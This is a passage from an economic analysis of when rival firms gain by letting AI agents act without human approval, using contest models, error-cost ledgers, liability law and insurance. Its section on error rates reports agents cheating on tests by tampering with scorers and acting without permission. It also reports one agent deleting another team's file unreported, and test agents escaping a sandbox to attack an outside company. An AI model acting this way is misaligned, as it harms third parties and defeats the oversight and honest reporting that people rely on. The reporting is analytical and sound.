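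The gap between the two thresholds widens with more competitors. With ten equal firms and the same $30,000 error bill, the threshold is 59% if the other nine are restrained and 111% if all nine have switched. Both thresholds are high partly because the bill is now half of the $60,000 that each firm earns. If the bill is $6,000, which is 10% of the firm's earnings as in the two-firm example, the thresholds are only 11.2% and 12.3%.

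A crowded market can therefore make switching easier to justify, even though each rival's switch makes it slightly harder. If a firm produces 10% more, its sales rise by nearly 10% when it has a tenth of the market, but only by about 5% when it has half.

### When spending adjusts too

So far, each firm's spending has been fixed. Suppose instead that the firms see each other's approval rules before deciding how much to spend on the contest. Autonomy multiplies the output that each dollar buys.

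Corchón gives the equilibrium for two firms of unequal effectiveness when *m* = 1. If *q* is a firm's chance of winning when both spend the same amount, each firm spends *q*(1 - *q*) times the prize. Since their spending is equal, the firm wins with probability *q*, and its expected profit before any error bill is *q* - *q*(1 - *q*), or *q*², times the prize. If two equally effective firms compete for a $600,000 prize, each spends $150,000 and has an expected profit of $150,000.

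In the example, this gives a threshold of 21.1% against a restrained rival and 23.6% against one that has switched, compared with 22.2% for both when spending is fixed. The thresholds differ because rivals spend most when they are evenly matched, as Sahm (2010) also notes in *The Contest Winner* for risk-neutral contestants. The first firm to switch makes the contest less even, so both firms spend less. If the other firm then switches, the contest is even again and both spend more.

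At a premium of 22.2%, for example, the first firm to switch wins an extra $30,000 of business and spends $1,500 less, a gain of $31,500. The other firm would win back the $30,000 by following but would spend $1,500 more, a gain of $28,500. Because the error bill is $30,000, only the first firm should switch. Two identical firms again end up with different policies, here at any premium between 21.1% and 23.6%.

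The gap between the two thresholds grows quickly as errors become more costly. If errors cost 20% of the prize, the threshold is 104% against a restrained rival and 247% against one that has switched. Once they cost 25%, no premium can justify switching after a rival has, because a firm in an even contest keeps only a quarter of the prize after its spending.

These effects depend on the rival noticing the firm's choice. If a firm can switch secretly and its rival keeps spending $150,000, the threshold in the example is about 22.2% again, even if the firm adjusts its own spending. The threshold is also about 22.2% for a firm that secretly stays restrained while its rival believes both have switched.

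#### Discouraging the underdog

Kräkel (2005), in *Doping in Contest-Like Situations*, studied a contest in which two unequal players decide whether to dope and then how much effort to make. Doping by the favourite always reduces both players' effort because it makes the contest more uneven, while doping by the underdog can increase both players' effort by making the contest closer. Kräkel concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the favourite is more likely to dope, partly because doping saves the favourite effort.

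By the same reasoning, if each actor faces a $30,000 error bill and the underdog is restrained, the 80% favourite's threshold falls from 42% with fixed spending to 22.6% with adjustable spending. At a 22.6% premium, the favourite wins about $18,400 more business and saves about $11,600 in spending, because the underdog competes less hard. If the underdog has switched, the favourite's threshold is 20.8%.

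The underdog's threshold is much higher, at 71% against a restrained favourite. If the favourite has switched, no premium is large enough to make the underdog follow. At best, following would restore the underdog's original position, in which it keeps $24,000 a month after its spending, which is less than its error bill. With adjustable spending, the favourite is the first to switch as the premium rises, whereas with fixed spending it was the underdog.

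With three equal firms, adjustable spending lowers all the thresholds. They still rise as rivals switch, from 17.1% if both rivals are restrained to 18.4% if one has switched and 20.7% if both have. In contests with more than two players, differences in spending magnify an advantage. In an example of Corchón's, three contestants would have chances of 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% if they all spent the same. In equilibrium, the weakest spends half as much as each of the others, and the chances become 43%, 43% and 14%. A firm therefore gains more business from the premium than it would with fixed spending.

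In Gan's model of AI laboratories, rivals can also respond in either direction. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to put toward making its AI more capable, which brings it closer to a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin them all. If one of several equal laboratories slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too when the prize is large compared with what each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up when the prize is smaller. With three laboratories, their response changes direction when the prize is three times that guaranteed value. Gan's main example has exactly this ratio, so a slight slowdown by one laboratory does not change its rivals' speed, but a larger one slows them.

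## Winner-take-all and proportional prizes

The thresholds in the last section apply whether firms compete for a single contract or divide a market. "Winner-take-all" can mean that the prize is indivisible, so only one contestant can have it, or that a small lead is enough to win it. Indivisibility doesn't change the threshold for a risk-neutral actor. But between equal firms, the threshold falls when small leads decide the outcome, so a smaller productivity edge is enough to make a restrained firm drop human approval.

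### Indivisible prizes and decisive leads

Whether a prize can be divided is separate from how much a small advantage affects who gets it. When a city awards a bus contract, one company gets all of it, but if the officials have only rough proposals to go on, a company that would run the buses 10% better may win only slightly more often than its rival. In a market with thousands of customers, many firms could each have a share, but if every customer buys from the cheapest supplier, a tiny price advantage wins them all. In *Markets for Influence*, Menezes and Quiggin (2009) describe a political version in which candidates pay for votes and every voter chooses the candidate who offers more. The candidates outbid each other until winning is worth no more than it costs.

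Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, fit the three standard contests into one model. Two players each choose an effort, and a player's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, which represents luck. The contests differ in how performance determines who gets the prize:

- The best performer takes the whole prize. This is similar to the tournament that the economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen analysed in 1981, in which employees might compete for a promotion. Without luck, it becomes an all-pay auction, where every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize.
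- A lottery gives the whole prize to one player, whose chance of winning equals its share of the total performance. Tullock's formula with *m* = 1 describes this contest.
- The players divide the prize in proportion to their performance.

A 55% chance of the prize has the same average value as a 55% share. The firm also loses the same amount from its errors in both cases, so the threshold for switching is the same whether the prize is winner-take-all or proportional.

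A calculation with Cason and colleagues' model gives the threshold for all three contests, using the running example of two equal firms with an error bill of 5% of the prize and holding their efforts fixed. In the experiment described below, the random factor ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 when luck plays a small part and from 0 to 2 when it plays a large part.

| Contest | Threshold with little luck | Threshold with much luck |
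|---|---|---|
| Best performer wins | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| Lottery weighted by performance | 23% | 30% |
| Prize shared by performance | 23% | 30% |

The best-performer contest and the lottery both give everything to one player, but the threshold is roughly three to four times as high in the lottery. Dividing the prize instead of drawing lots for it changes nothing. (The lottery's thresholds are above the 22% of the last section because luck now affects performance before the draw takes place.)

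### When the best performer always wins

If luck plays no part, the firm with the higher output always wins, as in the ratio form when *m* grows without limit. Between otherwise equal firms, any productivity edge then justifies switching, whether or not the rival has switched, as long as errors cost less than half the prize.

When the firms are unequal, the premium has to be large enough to close the gap between them. Suppose one firm's supervised agents settle 120 requests a day and the other's settle 100. The smaller firm always loses, and with a premium of 15% it would still lose and would also have to cover the cost of errors. It needs a premium of 20% to tie and slightly more to win. The larger firm already gets the whole prize, so it has no reason to switch first.

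A more decisive contest therefore doesn't always make switching more attractive. Against a restrained rival, the smaller firm's threshold falls from 22% at *m* = 1 to 7% at *m* = 3 and 4% at *m* = 10. It then rises to 9% at *m* = 30 and 17% at *m* = 100, and approaches 20% as *m* increases further. The threshold rises because at *m* = 100 the smaller firm has almost no chance of winning until it has nearly caught up, whereas at *m* = 10 it already has a 14% chance, which a small improvement raises considerably.

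If autonomy would bring both firms the same premium, the larger one can always retake the lead by switching too. With a premium of 30%, for example, the firms go through the same cycle of switching and restoring human approval as in the last section. The only equilibrium is again in mixed strategies, with the larger firm switching 95% of the time and the smaller one 5%. Guarding against the smaller firm's switch lowers the larger firm's average earnings from $600,000 to $570,000 a month, a loss equal to its whole error bill.

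#### If spending adjusts as well

These results assume that the firms' spending is fixed. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, analyze contests in which contestants choose how much to spend and the highest spender always wins. A rival could beat any predictable amount by spending slightly more, so in equilibrium contestants randomize their spending within a range. Two equal contestants each expect zero profit and together spend, on average, the full value of the prize. If one values the prize more, its expected profit equals the difference between the two valuations, and the other still expects zero. Baye and colleagues note that a difference in ability has the same effect as a difference in valuation.

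In the running example, the restrained firm might spend anything up to $600,000. A rival that has openly switched gets *A* times as much output for each dollar, so it can match that maximum with $600,000/*A* and keep the rest. A premium of 1% is worth only about $5,900 a month, far less than the error bill. Switching first pays once the premium reaches 5.3%, so a smaller edge is no longer enough.

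In this case, a firm never gains by switching after its rival has switched. If both switch, they are equal again and compete away the whole prize, and each still bears the losses from its own errors. One firm therefore switches and the other stays restrained, however large the premium is. In the last section, the same kind of split occurred at *m* = 1 when spending adjusted, but only within a narrow range of premiums.

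### The three contests in the laboratory

Cason and colleagues tested their model on 144 students at Purdue University. Each student played 20 rounds of each contest, against a new, randomly chosen opponent every round. In each round, students received 100 tokens, competed for a prize of 100 more, and chose an effort between 0 and 100. The cost rose with the square of the effort, so an effort of 50 cost 25 tokens and an effort of 100 cost all 100. Luck had a small effect on the outcome in half of the sessions and a large effect in the other half.

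| Contest | Luck | Predicted effort | Average effort | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performer wins | Little | 70.7 | 62.4 | 6.7 |
| Best performer wins | Much | 50.0 | 51.2 | 20.8 |
| Weighted lottery | Little | 34.6 | 51.3 | 19.7 |
| Weighted lottery | Much | 31.1 | 46.1 | 25.8 |
| Shared prize | Little | 34.6 | 45.2 | 27.1 |
| Shared prize | Much | 31.1 | 42.4 | 28.9 |

As the theory predicts, the students competed hardest when the best performer won. More luck reduced their effort in all three contests, although the evidence was weak for the one in which they shared the prize. Both results fit the idea that people compete harder when a lead has more effect on the outcome.

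The theory did less well on the other two contests, the lottery and the shared prize. It predicts the same effort in both, but the students exceeded that prediction by nearly a half in the lottery and by about a third when they shared the prize. So making the prize indivisible raised effort, even though it makes no difference to average payoffs.

Part of the explanation may be that people like to win. To measure this, Cason and colleagues had the students compete for a prize worth nothing. Almost 60% still paid for some effort. The 15 who made the most effort for the worthless prize made about nine points more effort than the others in each contest with a real prize. The wish to win had its strongest effect in the lottery, where students exceeded the predicted effort most. Risk-averse students made about three to six points less effort than the rest, depending on the contest. The researchers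 found no link between effort and students' dislike of unequal payoffs.

A firm's managers may also care about winning for its own sake, which would lower their threshold. If they valued winning at $120,000 a month on top of the $600,000, the $30,000 cost of errors would be 4.2% of what they were competing for instead of 5%. At *m* = 1, their threshold would fall from 22% to 18%. This is only an illustration, because the students chose how hard to try, not whether to use a technology that might make costly mistakes.

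### Why weaker contestants stay in

Everybody had to take part in the laboratory contests above. *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) reports an earlier experiment in which people could choose whether to compete, and far more of them entered when contestants shared the prize. Participants added up sets of five two-digit numbers for five minutes. In each round, 69 students chose between earning 40 cents for every correct answer and entering a four-person contest for $20. In some rounds the best performer took the $20, and in others the contestants divided it in proportion to their correct answers. The opponents were earlier participants whose scores the researchers had recorded. Before choosing, the students saw how well each opponent had done at 40 cents an answer.

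| Opponents | Entry when the best performer won | Entry when contestants shared the prize |
|---|---|---|
| A group with a "superstar" | 7% | 51% |
| A stronger group | 25% | 43% |
| A weaker group | 91% | 93% |
| All rounds | 41% | 62% |

The shared prize attracted weaker contestants without deterring stronger ones. Entrants did about equally well in both kinds of contest, but more people entered when the prize was shared, so together they solved 40% more problems.

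The experiment can't show whether indivisibility or decisiveness kept the weaker students out, because the two kinds of contest differed in both. A lottery weighted by correct answers would have separated them, since its prize is indivisible but it gives a weak contestant the same average reward as a prize shared in proportion to correct answers. In theory, decisiveness rather than indivisibility should discourage a risk-neutral contestant.

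More firms therefore have an incentive to switch to autonomy in a market with low decisiveness. At *m* = 1, a firm with a quarter of the leader's output has 20% of the business, and in the last section it needed a premium of 33% to switch against a restrained rival. If the best performer always won, the firm would need a premium of 300%. In that case, it might do better to leave the market, or to stay restrained and serve customers the leader neglects.

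The students were also too willing to enter. The researchers estimated that 36% of those who entered would have earned more by taking the payment per answer, while only 8.5% of those who stayed out should have entered. If managers similarly overrate their prospects, they may expect a larger premium than autonomy will bring, and switch when they should stay restrained.

### When the market grows

So far, the prize has been $600,000 however much the firms produce. Menezes and Quiggin point out that such a Tullock contest is equivalent to a market where total revenue is constant, because the price falls just enough to offset any increase in output. In other markets, the firms' choices determine both the size of the prize and each firm's share.

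Suppose instead that the prize grows in proportion to the firms' total output, with *m* still 1. If one firm produces 10% more, total output rises by 5% and the prize grows to $630,000. The firm's share is 52.4%, so it gets $330,000, 10% more than before. A 10% premium therefore covers the $30,000 error bill exactly, and the threshold falls from 22% to 10%.

With a fixed prize, the same extra output brings in only $14,300, because each additional request the firm settles slightly lowers the value of every request, including those its agents were already settling. In the growing market, settling more requests does not reduce what the firm earns from the ones it already settles.

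The rival also keeps its $300,000, so the firms are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. With a premium of 15%, each firm would earn $315,000 after losses from errors if both switched, and $300,000 if both stayed restrained. An agreement to keep human approval would cost them money, at least while each firm bears all the losses from its own errors. The growing market removes the pressure from rivals but makes switching more attractive.

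Market growth matters less when the contest is more decisive, because most of the gain then comes from taking the rival's customers. For small error bills, the threshold is roughly 4*l*/(*m* + 1) in the growing market and 4*l*/*m* in the fixed one. At *m* = 3, growth lowers the threshold only from 7% to 5%.

In many markets, the prize grows less than in step with output. How much it grows depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. The prize stays fixed if the elasticity is one, and grows in step with output only if the elasticity is extremely high. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated short-run elasticities just above one for AI models that businesses pay for by usage. They compared day-to-day price changes among companies offering the same model. With an elasticity of 1.1,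 the threshold in the running example would be about 20%, close to the figure for a fixed prize.

Demand across the whole market is probably less elastic than that, because a company that cuts its price takes some customers from its competitors. If the elasticity were 0.8, extra output would shrink the prize, and the threshold would rise to about 33%.

Better products may expand a market even if cheaper ones don't. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* summarises findings by Fradkin and coauthors that most of the demand for a new model doesn't come from users of other developers' models. Some of that demand replaces the developer's own sales, though. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's new Sonnet models took customers mainly from earlier Sonnet models. This evidence is about selling access to AI, and demand for the work firms do with AI agents may behave differently.

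### When a firm needs a minimum size

A shared market can still work like a winner-take-all contest if firms can't survive below a certain size. For example, if the prize is again fixed at $600,000 with *m* = 1, each firm gets $300,000. If each needs at least $288,000 of business a month, perhaps because large customers won't sign with a smaller supplier, both are only $12,000 above the minimum.

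If one firm switches and gains a 10% premium, the restrained firm's business falls by $14,300 a month to $285,700. Without a minimum size, the restrained firm would do better to accept that loss than to follow. With a minimum of $288,000, it loses everything unless it follows. Following would restore its $300,000 at a cost of $30,000 in errors, so it should follow. The minimum lowers its threshold against a rival that has switched from 22% to 8.3%, the premium at which its business would fall to $288,000.

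A firm also gains by switching first when the productivity edge exceeds 8.3% and its rival stays restrained, because it then drives the rival out and takes the whole market. Small leads have become decisive, although each customer still chooses between the firms individually.

The minimum size matters only if the firm's distance from it is smaller than the cost of errors. Here the distance is $12,000 and errors cost $30,000. A firm that could survive on $200,000 would already have switched at a premium of 22%, and it would be in danger only at premiums above 100%.

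If only one firm is close to being driven out, it still needs a premium of 22% to switch first but only 8.3% to follow. At a premium of 10%, its rival can drive it out by switching, but loses money if the endangered firm follows. The rival's decision therefore depends on whether it expects the endangered firm to follow in time.

Whether the firm can survive by following its rival also depends on whether it needs a minimum amount of business or a minimum profit. If lenders would close it whenever its profit after errors fell below $288,000, following would not save it, because its profit would be only $270,000. A restrained firm is safer in a market that grows in proportion to output, because it keeps its $300,000 of business when the rival switches.

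## Counting the cost of errors

So far we have assumed that errors cost $30,000 a month. A real firm would have to work out this cost from its own records, and the result depends on who pays for the errors and whether they become more numerous as output grows. At *m* = 1, these two factors can move the threshold in the running example from 22% to zero, or to 86%.

### The monthly ledger

To calculate the error bill, a firm needs to know:

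- how many tasks its agents carry out (*n*)
- the error rate with human review (*e*0) and without it (*e*1)
- the average cost of an error (*c*), and the share of that cost the firm itself pays (*s*)
- how much switching adds to the monthly chance of a rare large loss (*h*), and what such a loss would cost the firm (*D*)
- what it costs to review one task (*r*), which the firm saves by switching

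The bill is then:

L = n(e1 - e0)cs + hD - nr

Only the extra errors count. Reviewers miss some mistakes, and the restrained firm pays for those whatever it decides about approval.

Suppose each firm's agents in the example carry out 10,000 tasks a month (one customer request may involve several tasks). They make errors in 0.5% of tasks with review and 1.5% without it. An error costs the firm $200 in refunds and compensation, and a review costs $3. Without review, a firm's agents also have a 0.2% chance each month of causing a $20 million loss, perhaps by deleting thousands of customers' files. Review would prevent that loss.

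| Item | Calculation | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extra everyday errors | 10,000 × 1% × $200 | $20,000 |
| Review saved | 10,000 × $3 | -$30,000 |
| Rare large loss | 0.2% × $20 million | $40,000 |
| Error bill | | $30,000 |

The reviewers cost more than the everyday errors they prevent. Without the rare loss, switching would save the firm $10,000 even if its agents got no more done. The case for restraint therefore depends on an event that the firm should expect about once in 42 years.

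It also depends on reviewers paying attention. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the firm's reviewers caught the same proportion of everyday errors and large losses, they would prevent about $9,500 in losses a month at a cost of $30,000, so the firm would do better to improve its review or drop it.

### Lost output and damage

Some errors only waste work, while others do damage. Wasted work already lowers the autonomy premium, so only damage should be counted separately. A single error can do both. If a customer asks an agent to cancel order 123 and the agent cancels order 132 instead, the first customer's request is still unfulfilled, which lowers output, and the second customer is owed a refund, which counts as damage.

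A firm can easily count the same error twice. Suppose agents working alone get through 12,000 tasks a month but have to redo 1,000 of them. Useful output is 11,000, so the premium is 10%. If the firm's accountant also adds the 1,000 failures to the bill at $20 each and changes no other entry, the bill rises from $30,000 to $50,000. At *m* = 3, this raises the threshold from 7% to 12%, above the premium, so the firm stays restrained when it should switch.

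The $20 charge would be right if the firm hired temporary staff to redo the failed tasks while its agents carried on with other work. But useful output would then be 12,000 and the premium 20%, above the 12% threshold.

If the firm moves the reviewers to other productive work, it still pays their wages, so it can count what they now produce but can't also count $30,000 as saved.

### When more work means more errors

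The ledger counts the cost of errors on 10,000 tasks whether or not the firm switches. That is reasonable if autonomy lets the agents do the same tasks faster. If they do more tasks instead, they also make more errors and have more chances to cause a large loss. Each percentage point of premium then means another 100 tasks, which add $300 in everyday error costs and $400 in expected large losses.

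Counting the cost of errors makes little difference in a decisive contest. The threshold rises from 6.9% to 8.3% at *m* = 3, and from 2.0% to 2.1% at *m* = 10. At *m* = 1, it rises from 22% to 86%, and even at the most profitable premium, about 93%, switching earns the firm only about $120 a month. This is because the first percentage point of premium brings in about $1,500 of business and each later point brings in less, while every point costs $700 in errors.

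Treating the cost of errors as fixed can make switching look much too attractive in markets where output only modestly affects who wins. A firm can check this by comparing the cost of errors on an additional task with the business the task would bring in.

### When the firm cannot pay

A $20 million loss is more than five years' profit for a firm that earns $300,000 a month. If the firm can lose at most $5 million before it goes bankrupt, the large loss costs it an average of only $10,000 a month instead of $40,000. The error bill falls to zero, and any productivity edge is enough to make the firm switch. (This is still true if more work means more errors, because the first percentage point of premium then costs $400 and brings in $1,500.)

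| Most the firm can lose | Error bill | Threshold at *m* = 1 | Threshold at *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $30,000 | 22% | 7% |
| $15 million | $20,000 | 14% | 5% |
| $10 million | $10,000 | 7% | 2% |
| $5 million | $0 | 0% | 0% |

The agents are no safer in the last row than in the first, but customers and creditors now bear $30,000 a month of the expected loss. Limited liability in effect subsidizes the firm's switch by that amount.

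The economist Steven Shavell analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). When injurers' assets are worth less than the harm they might cause, they treat any loss greater than their assets as if it only equalled their assets. If they are liable regardless of fault, they take too little care and engage too much in risky activities. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, because they would be paying to cover losses that their victims would otherwise bear.

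Shavell found that a fault-based rule can work better, because an injurer that takes proper care owes nothing under it. If a court regarded human approval as proper care, a restrained firm would pay for none of its 50 errors a month, and a firm that switched would pay for all 150. The extra cost of everyday errors would rise from $20,000 to $30,000, so the firm with $5 million to lose would have an error bill of $10,000 and a threshold of 7% at *m* = 1.

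The $5 million has to count everything the owners would lose in a bankruptcy, including future profits. Owners who expect to earn $300,000 a month for the next ten years have much more than $5 million at stake. The subsidy therefore matters most for young firms with little to lose, firms that expect their profits to disappear soon, and large companies that can put their agents in a thinly funded subsidiary.

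### What the law makes the firm pay

Even a firm with plenty of money pays only for the harm that the law or its contracts make it liable for. In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies no-fault liability to software, including AI systems. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), a summary of the directive, adds that if the defect is excessively difficult to prove, a court may accept proof that it was likely. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

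The directive leaves out many of the losses that an AI agent is likely to cause. Only individuals can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damaged property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. They cannot claim for financial loss alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan Chase's warning on 13 October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses themselves.

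Suppose the $20 million loss consists of $8 million in damage to private customers' files and $12 million in lost income for business customers. If the firm has to pay only the $8 million, the error bill falls from $30,000 to $6,000 and the threshold at *m* = 1 falls from 22% to 4%. Contracts with the business customers could make the firm liable for some or all of the other $12 million, which would raise both figures again.

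The directive targets manufacturers, including companies that sell an agent under their own brand. It doesn't cover services as such, so a firm that uses a bought agent to serve its customers will usually be liable to them under its contracts and national law instead. National parliaments have to put the directive into effect. Austria's government still had not submitted a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

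The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have gone further, but withdrew it three years later, in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right considered the existing AI Act sufficient. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

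Jahangir (2026) says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have made it more pressing to settle who is responsible when an agent causes harm during testing, before it is sold. The product liability directive may do little to help here, because it deals with products that a company has put on the market or into service.

### How insurance changes the bill

Insurance can strengthen or weaken restraint, depending on how the insurer prices it. If cover for the large loss costs $40,000 a month more without human approval, the error bill is $30,000 even for an insured firm with only $5 million to lose. If cover costs the same either way, the firm no longer counts the large loss when deciding whether to switch. Its error bill is then -$10,000, which means the insurer is subsidising the switch.

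Until recently, many American businesses had something close to the second kind of cover. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that ordinary liability policies paid for losses involving AI because they did not exclude such losses. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI.

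Insurers are just starting to use these exclusions. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quotes Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer who has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. McMullin expects many to do so soon.

Lyons finds the change reasonable because AI can repeat one mistake many times before anybody notices. A badly calibrated camera system on a production line might pass thousands of defective products and cause thousands of identical claims. Insurers also have few past losses on which to base a price.

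In the running example, losing silent cover would raise the error bill from -$10,000 to $30,000 for a firm that could pay the full $20 million. For a firm with only $5 million to lose, the bill would rise only to zero, and its victims could no longer count on an insurer for the other $15 million. Exclusions therefore encourage restraint most in firms that can afford to compensate people.

AI exclusions in insurance policies don't change the behavior of firms that haven't noticed them. In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally says that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it, and that many companies have lost cover without knowing. Kenneally has a commercial interest, as the founder of a company that aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks.

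Some firms may be able to buy insurance that reflects how they use their agents. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk. An insurer that monitors the agents could charge more when no human approves their actions. In later work, Shavell concluded that compulsory insurance improves incentives if insurers can observe how careful their clients are, but can weaken them otherwise. But unless other insurers shared the risk, Harbor's $10 million would cover only half of one large loss in the example.

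### What tests reveal about error rates

The error rates in the ledger are hypothetical. The closest public measurements come from tests of how often agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or by acting without permission. The security company Gray Swan includes such a test in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, the tracker reports the percentage of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

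Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The estimates are imprecise because there are so few scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

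A firm can't use these percentages directly to estimate the cost of errors. If 62.8% of 10,000 monthly tasks went wrong and each error cost $200, the total would be $1.26 million a month, more than twice the value of the market. The scenarios test how an agent behaves when it has an opportunity to cheat, which most customer requests don't offer. They also don't measure how many of these actions a human reviewer would have stopped, and the cost of errors depends on the difference between the rate at which agents take these actions and the rate at which a reviewer would stop them.

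Results also vary widely with the instructions and the method of detection. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports tests by the security company Dreadnode, which gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant failure, but for four models a stricter prompt increased cheating. An earlier audit by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from a similar set of tasks. NIST cautions that its figures show what its detection tool found and are not absolute claims about any model.

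Britain's AI Security Institute used an AI model to look for cheating by other models in its cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The institute treats these results as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss cases.

These tests are more useful for choosing between models than for estimating the cost of errors. A firm whose agent cheats in half its runs has good reason to expect more errors from autonomy than a firm whose agent cheats in 1%. A firm that wants to estimate its own *e*0 and *e*1 could let its agents handle a random sample of low-risk tasks without approval and have people check the results afterwards.

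### From error rates to costs

Two agents with the same error rate can do very different amounts of damage. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, the agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The other team might lose a few minutes' work if it had a copy, but could lose weeks of work if it didn't.

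Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gives some idea of how much severity varies. The project collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents and used an AI model, which classified 40.7% of the incidents as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to report an agent that destroyed their work than one that made a harmless mistake.

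Even if the percentages were accurate, the average cost would be very uncertain. Suppose a negligible incident costs nothing, a minor one $50, a significant one $1,000 and a severe one $50,000. The average is then about $1,900, and severe incidents account for 90% of it. If a severe incident cost $500,000 instead, the average would be about $17,200 with the same error rate and mix of incidents.

Past losses may also be a poor guide to future ones. According to the project's accompanying essay, the worst losses so far were in the thousands of dollars, and they were this small because people still give the models small jobs. AISI warns that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheat no more often, as The Decoder reports in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A firm that gives its agents access to more valuable systems should therefore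 raise *c* and *D* in its ledger, even if its error rate is falling.

### When outsiders bear the damage

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

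Hugging Face had no part in the test, but it had to investigate the attack. Its costs would count towards OpenAI's cost of errors only if OpenAI paid compensation or lost business as a result. Such an attack could therefore cost society much more than it costs the company running the agents, or much less if public anger drove customers away.

Careful organisations can cause this kind of harm too. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by AISI itself. These incidents show that agents can harm outsiders, but not how often they will. Estimating the expected harm would require the number of comparable runs in which nothing happened and the amount of harm each incident caused.

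### Losses too rare to estimate

The 0.2% chance of a $20 million loss does more than any other entry to keep the firm restrained, but it is also the hardest to justify. A firm that has never had such a loss can't tell from its own records whether the chance is 0.2% or 0.02%, so one might object that the threshold is no better than a guess.

The firm can instead calculate how likely the loss would have to be to change its decision. Switching breaks even when the expected large loss equals the business gained plus the net saving on review and everyday errors. If *G* is the value of the business gained, the break-even chance is:

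h* = [G + nr - n(e1 - e0)cs] / D

In the example, the net saving is $10,000. The table gives the break-even chance, assuming a 10% premium, a fixed number of tasks and a firm that can pay the full $20 million.

| Decisiveness | Business gained per month | Break-even chance per month | Equivalent frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 1 | $14,300 | 0.12% | Once in 69 years |
| *m* = 3 | $42,600 | 0.26% | Once in 32 years |
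| *m* = 10 | $133,000 | 0.72% | Once in 12 years |

At *m* = 3, the firm only has to judge whether its agents would cause such a loss more or less than once in 32 years. If its advisers all put the figure well above that, or all put it well below, their exact estimates don't matter. If some say once in ten years and others once in a hundred, the firm can't settle the question from the calculation alone, but it knows which disagreement it needs to resolve. A firm that fears ruin would insist on a lower chance than the table gives.

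The size of the loss may be just as uncertain. A firm that could pay any amount would decide by the expected loss, so at *m* = 3 a 0.26% chance of losing $20 million has the same effect on its decision as a 0.05% chance of losing $100 million. For a firm with only $5 million to lose, the size of a loss above that amount hardly matters. It would switch unless it expected such a loss more than once in about eight years. Limited liability makes the firm's calculation easier, but a regulator still has to estimate the whole loss.

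A firm needs a long record to show that the monthly chance of a loss is below the break-even point. By a standard statistical rule, if no loss occurs in *N* independent months, one can be 95% confident that the monthly chance is below about 3/*N*. To rule out a chance of 0.26%, the firm would need about 1,140 months, or 95 years, without a loss. No firm can wait that long, but 95 similar firms could collect the evidence in one year if they shared their records.

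The rule assumes that each firm's outcome is independent of the others'. If all 95 use the same model, a single hidden flaw could affect them all at once, so a quiet year would be much weaker evidence than it seems.

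## The threshold when one actor's failure can ruin all

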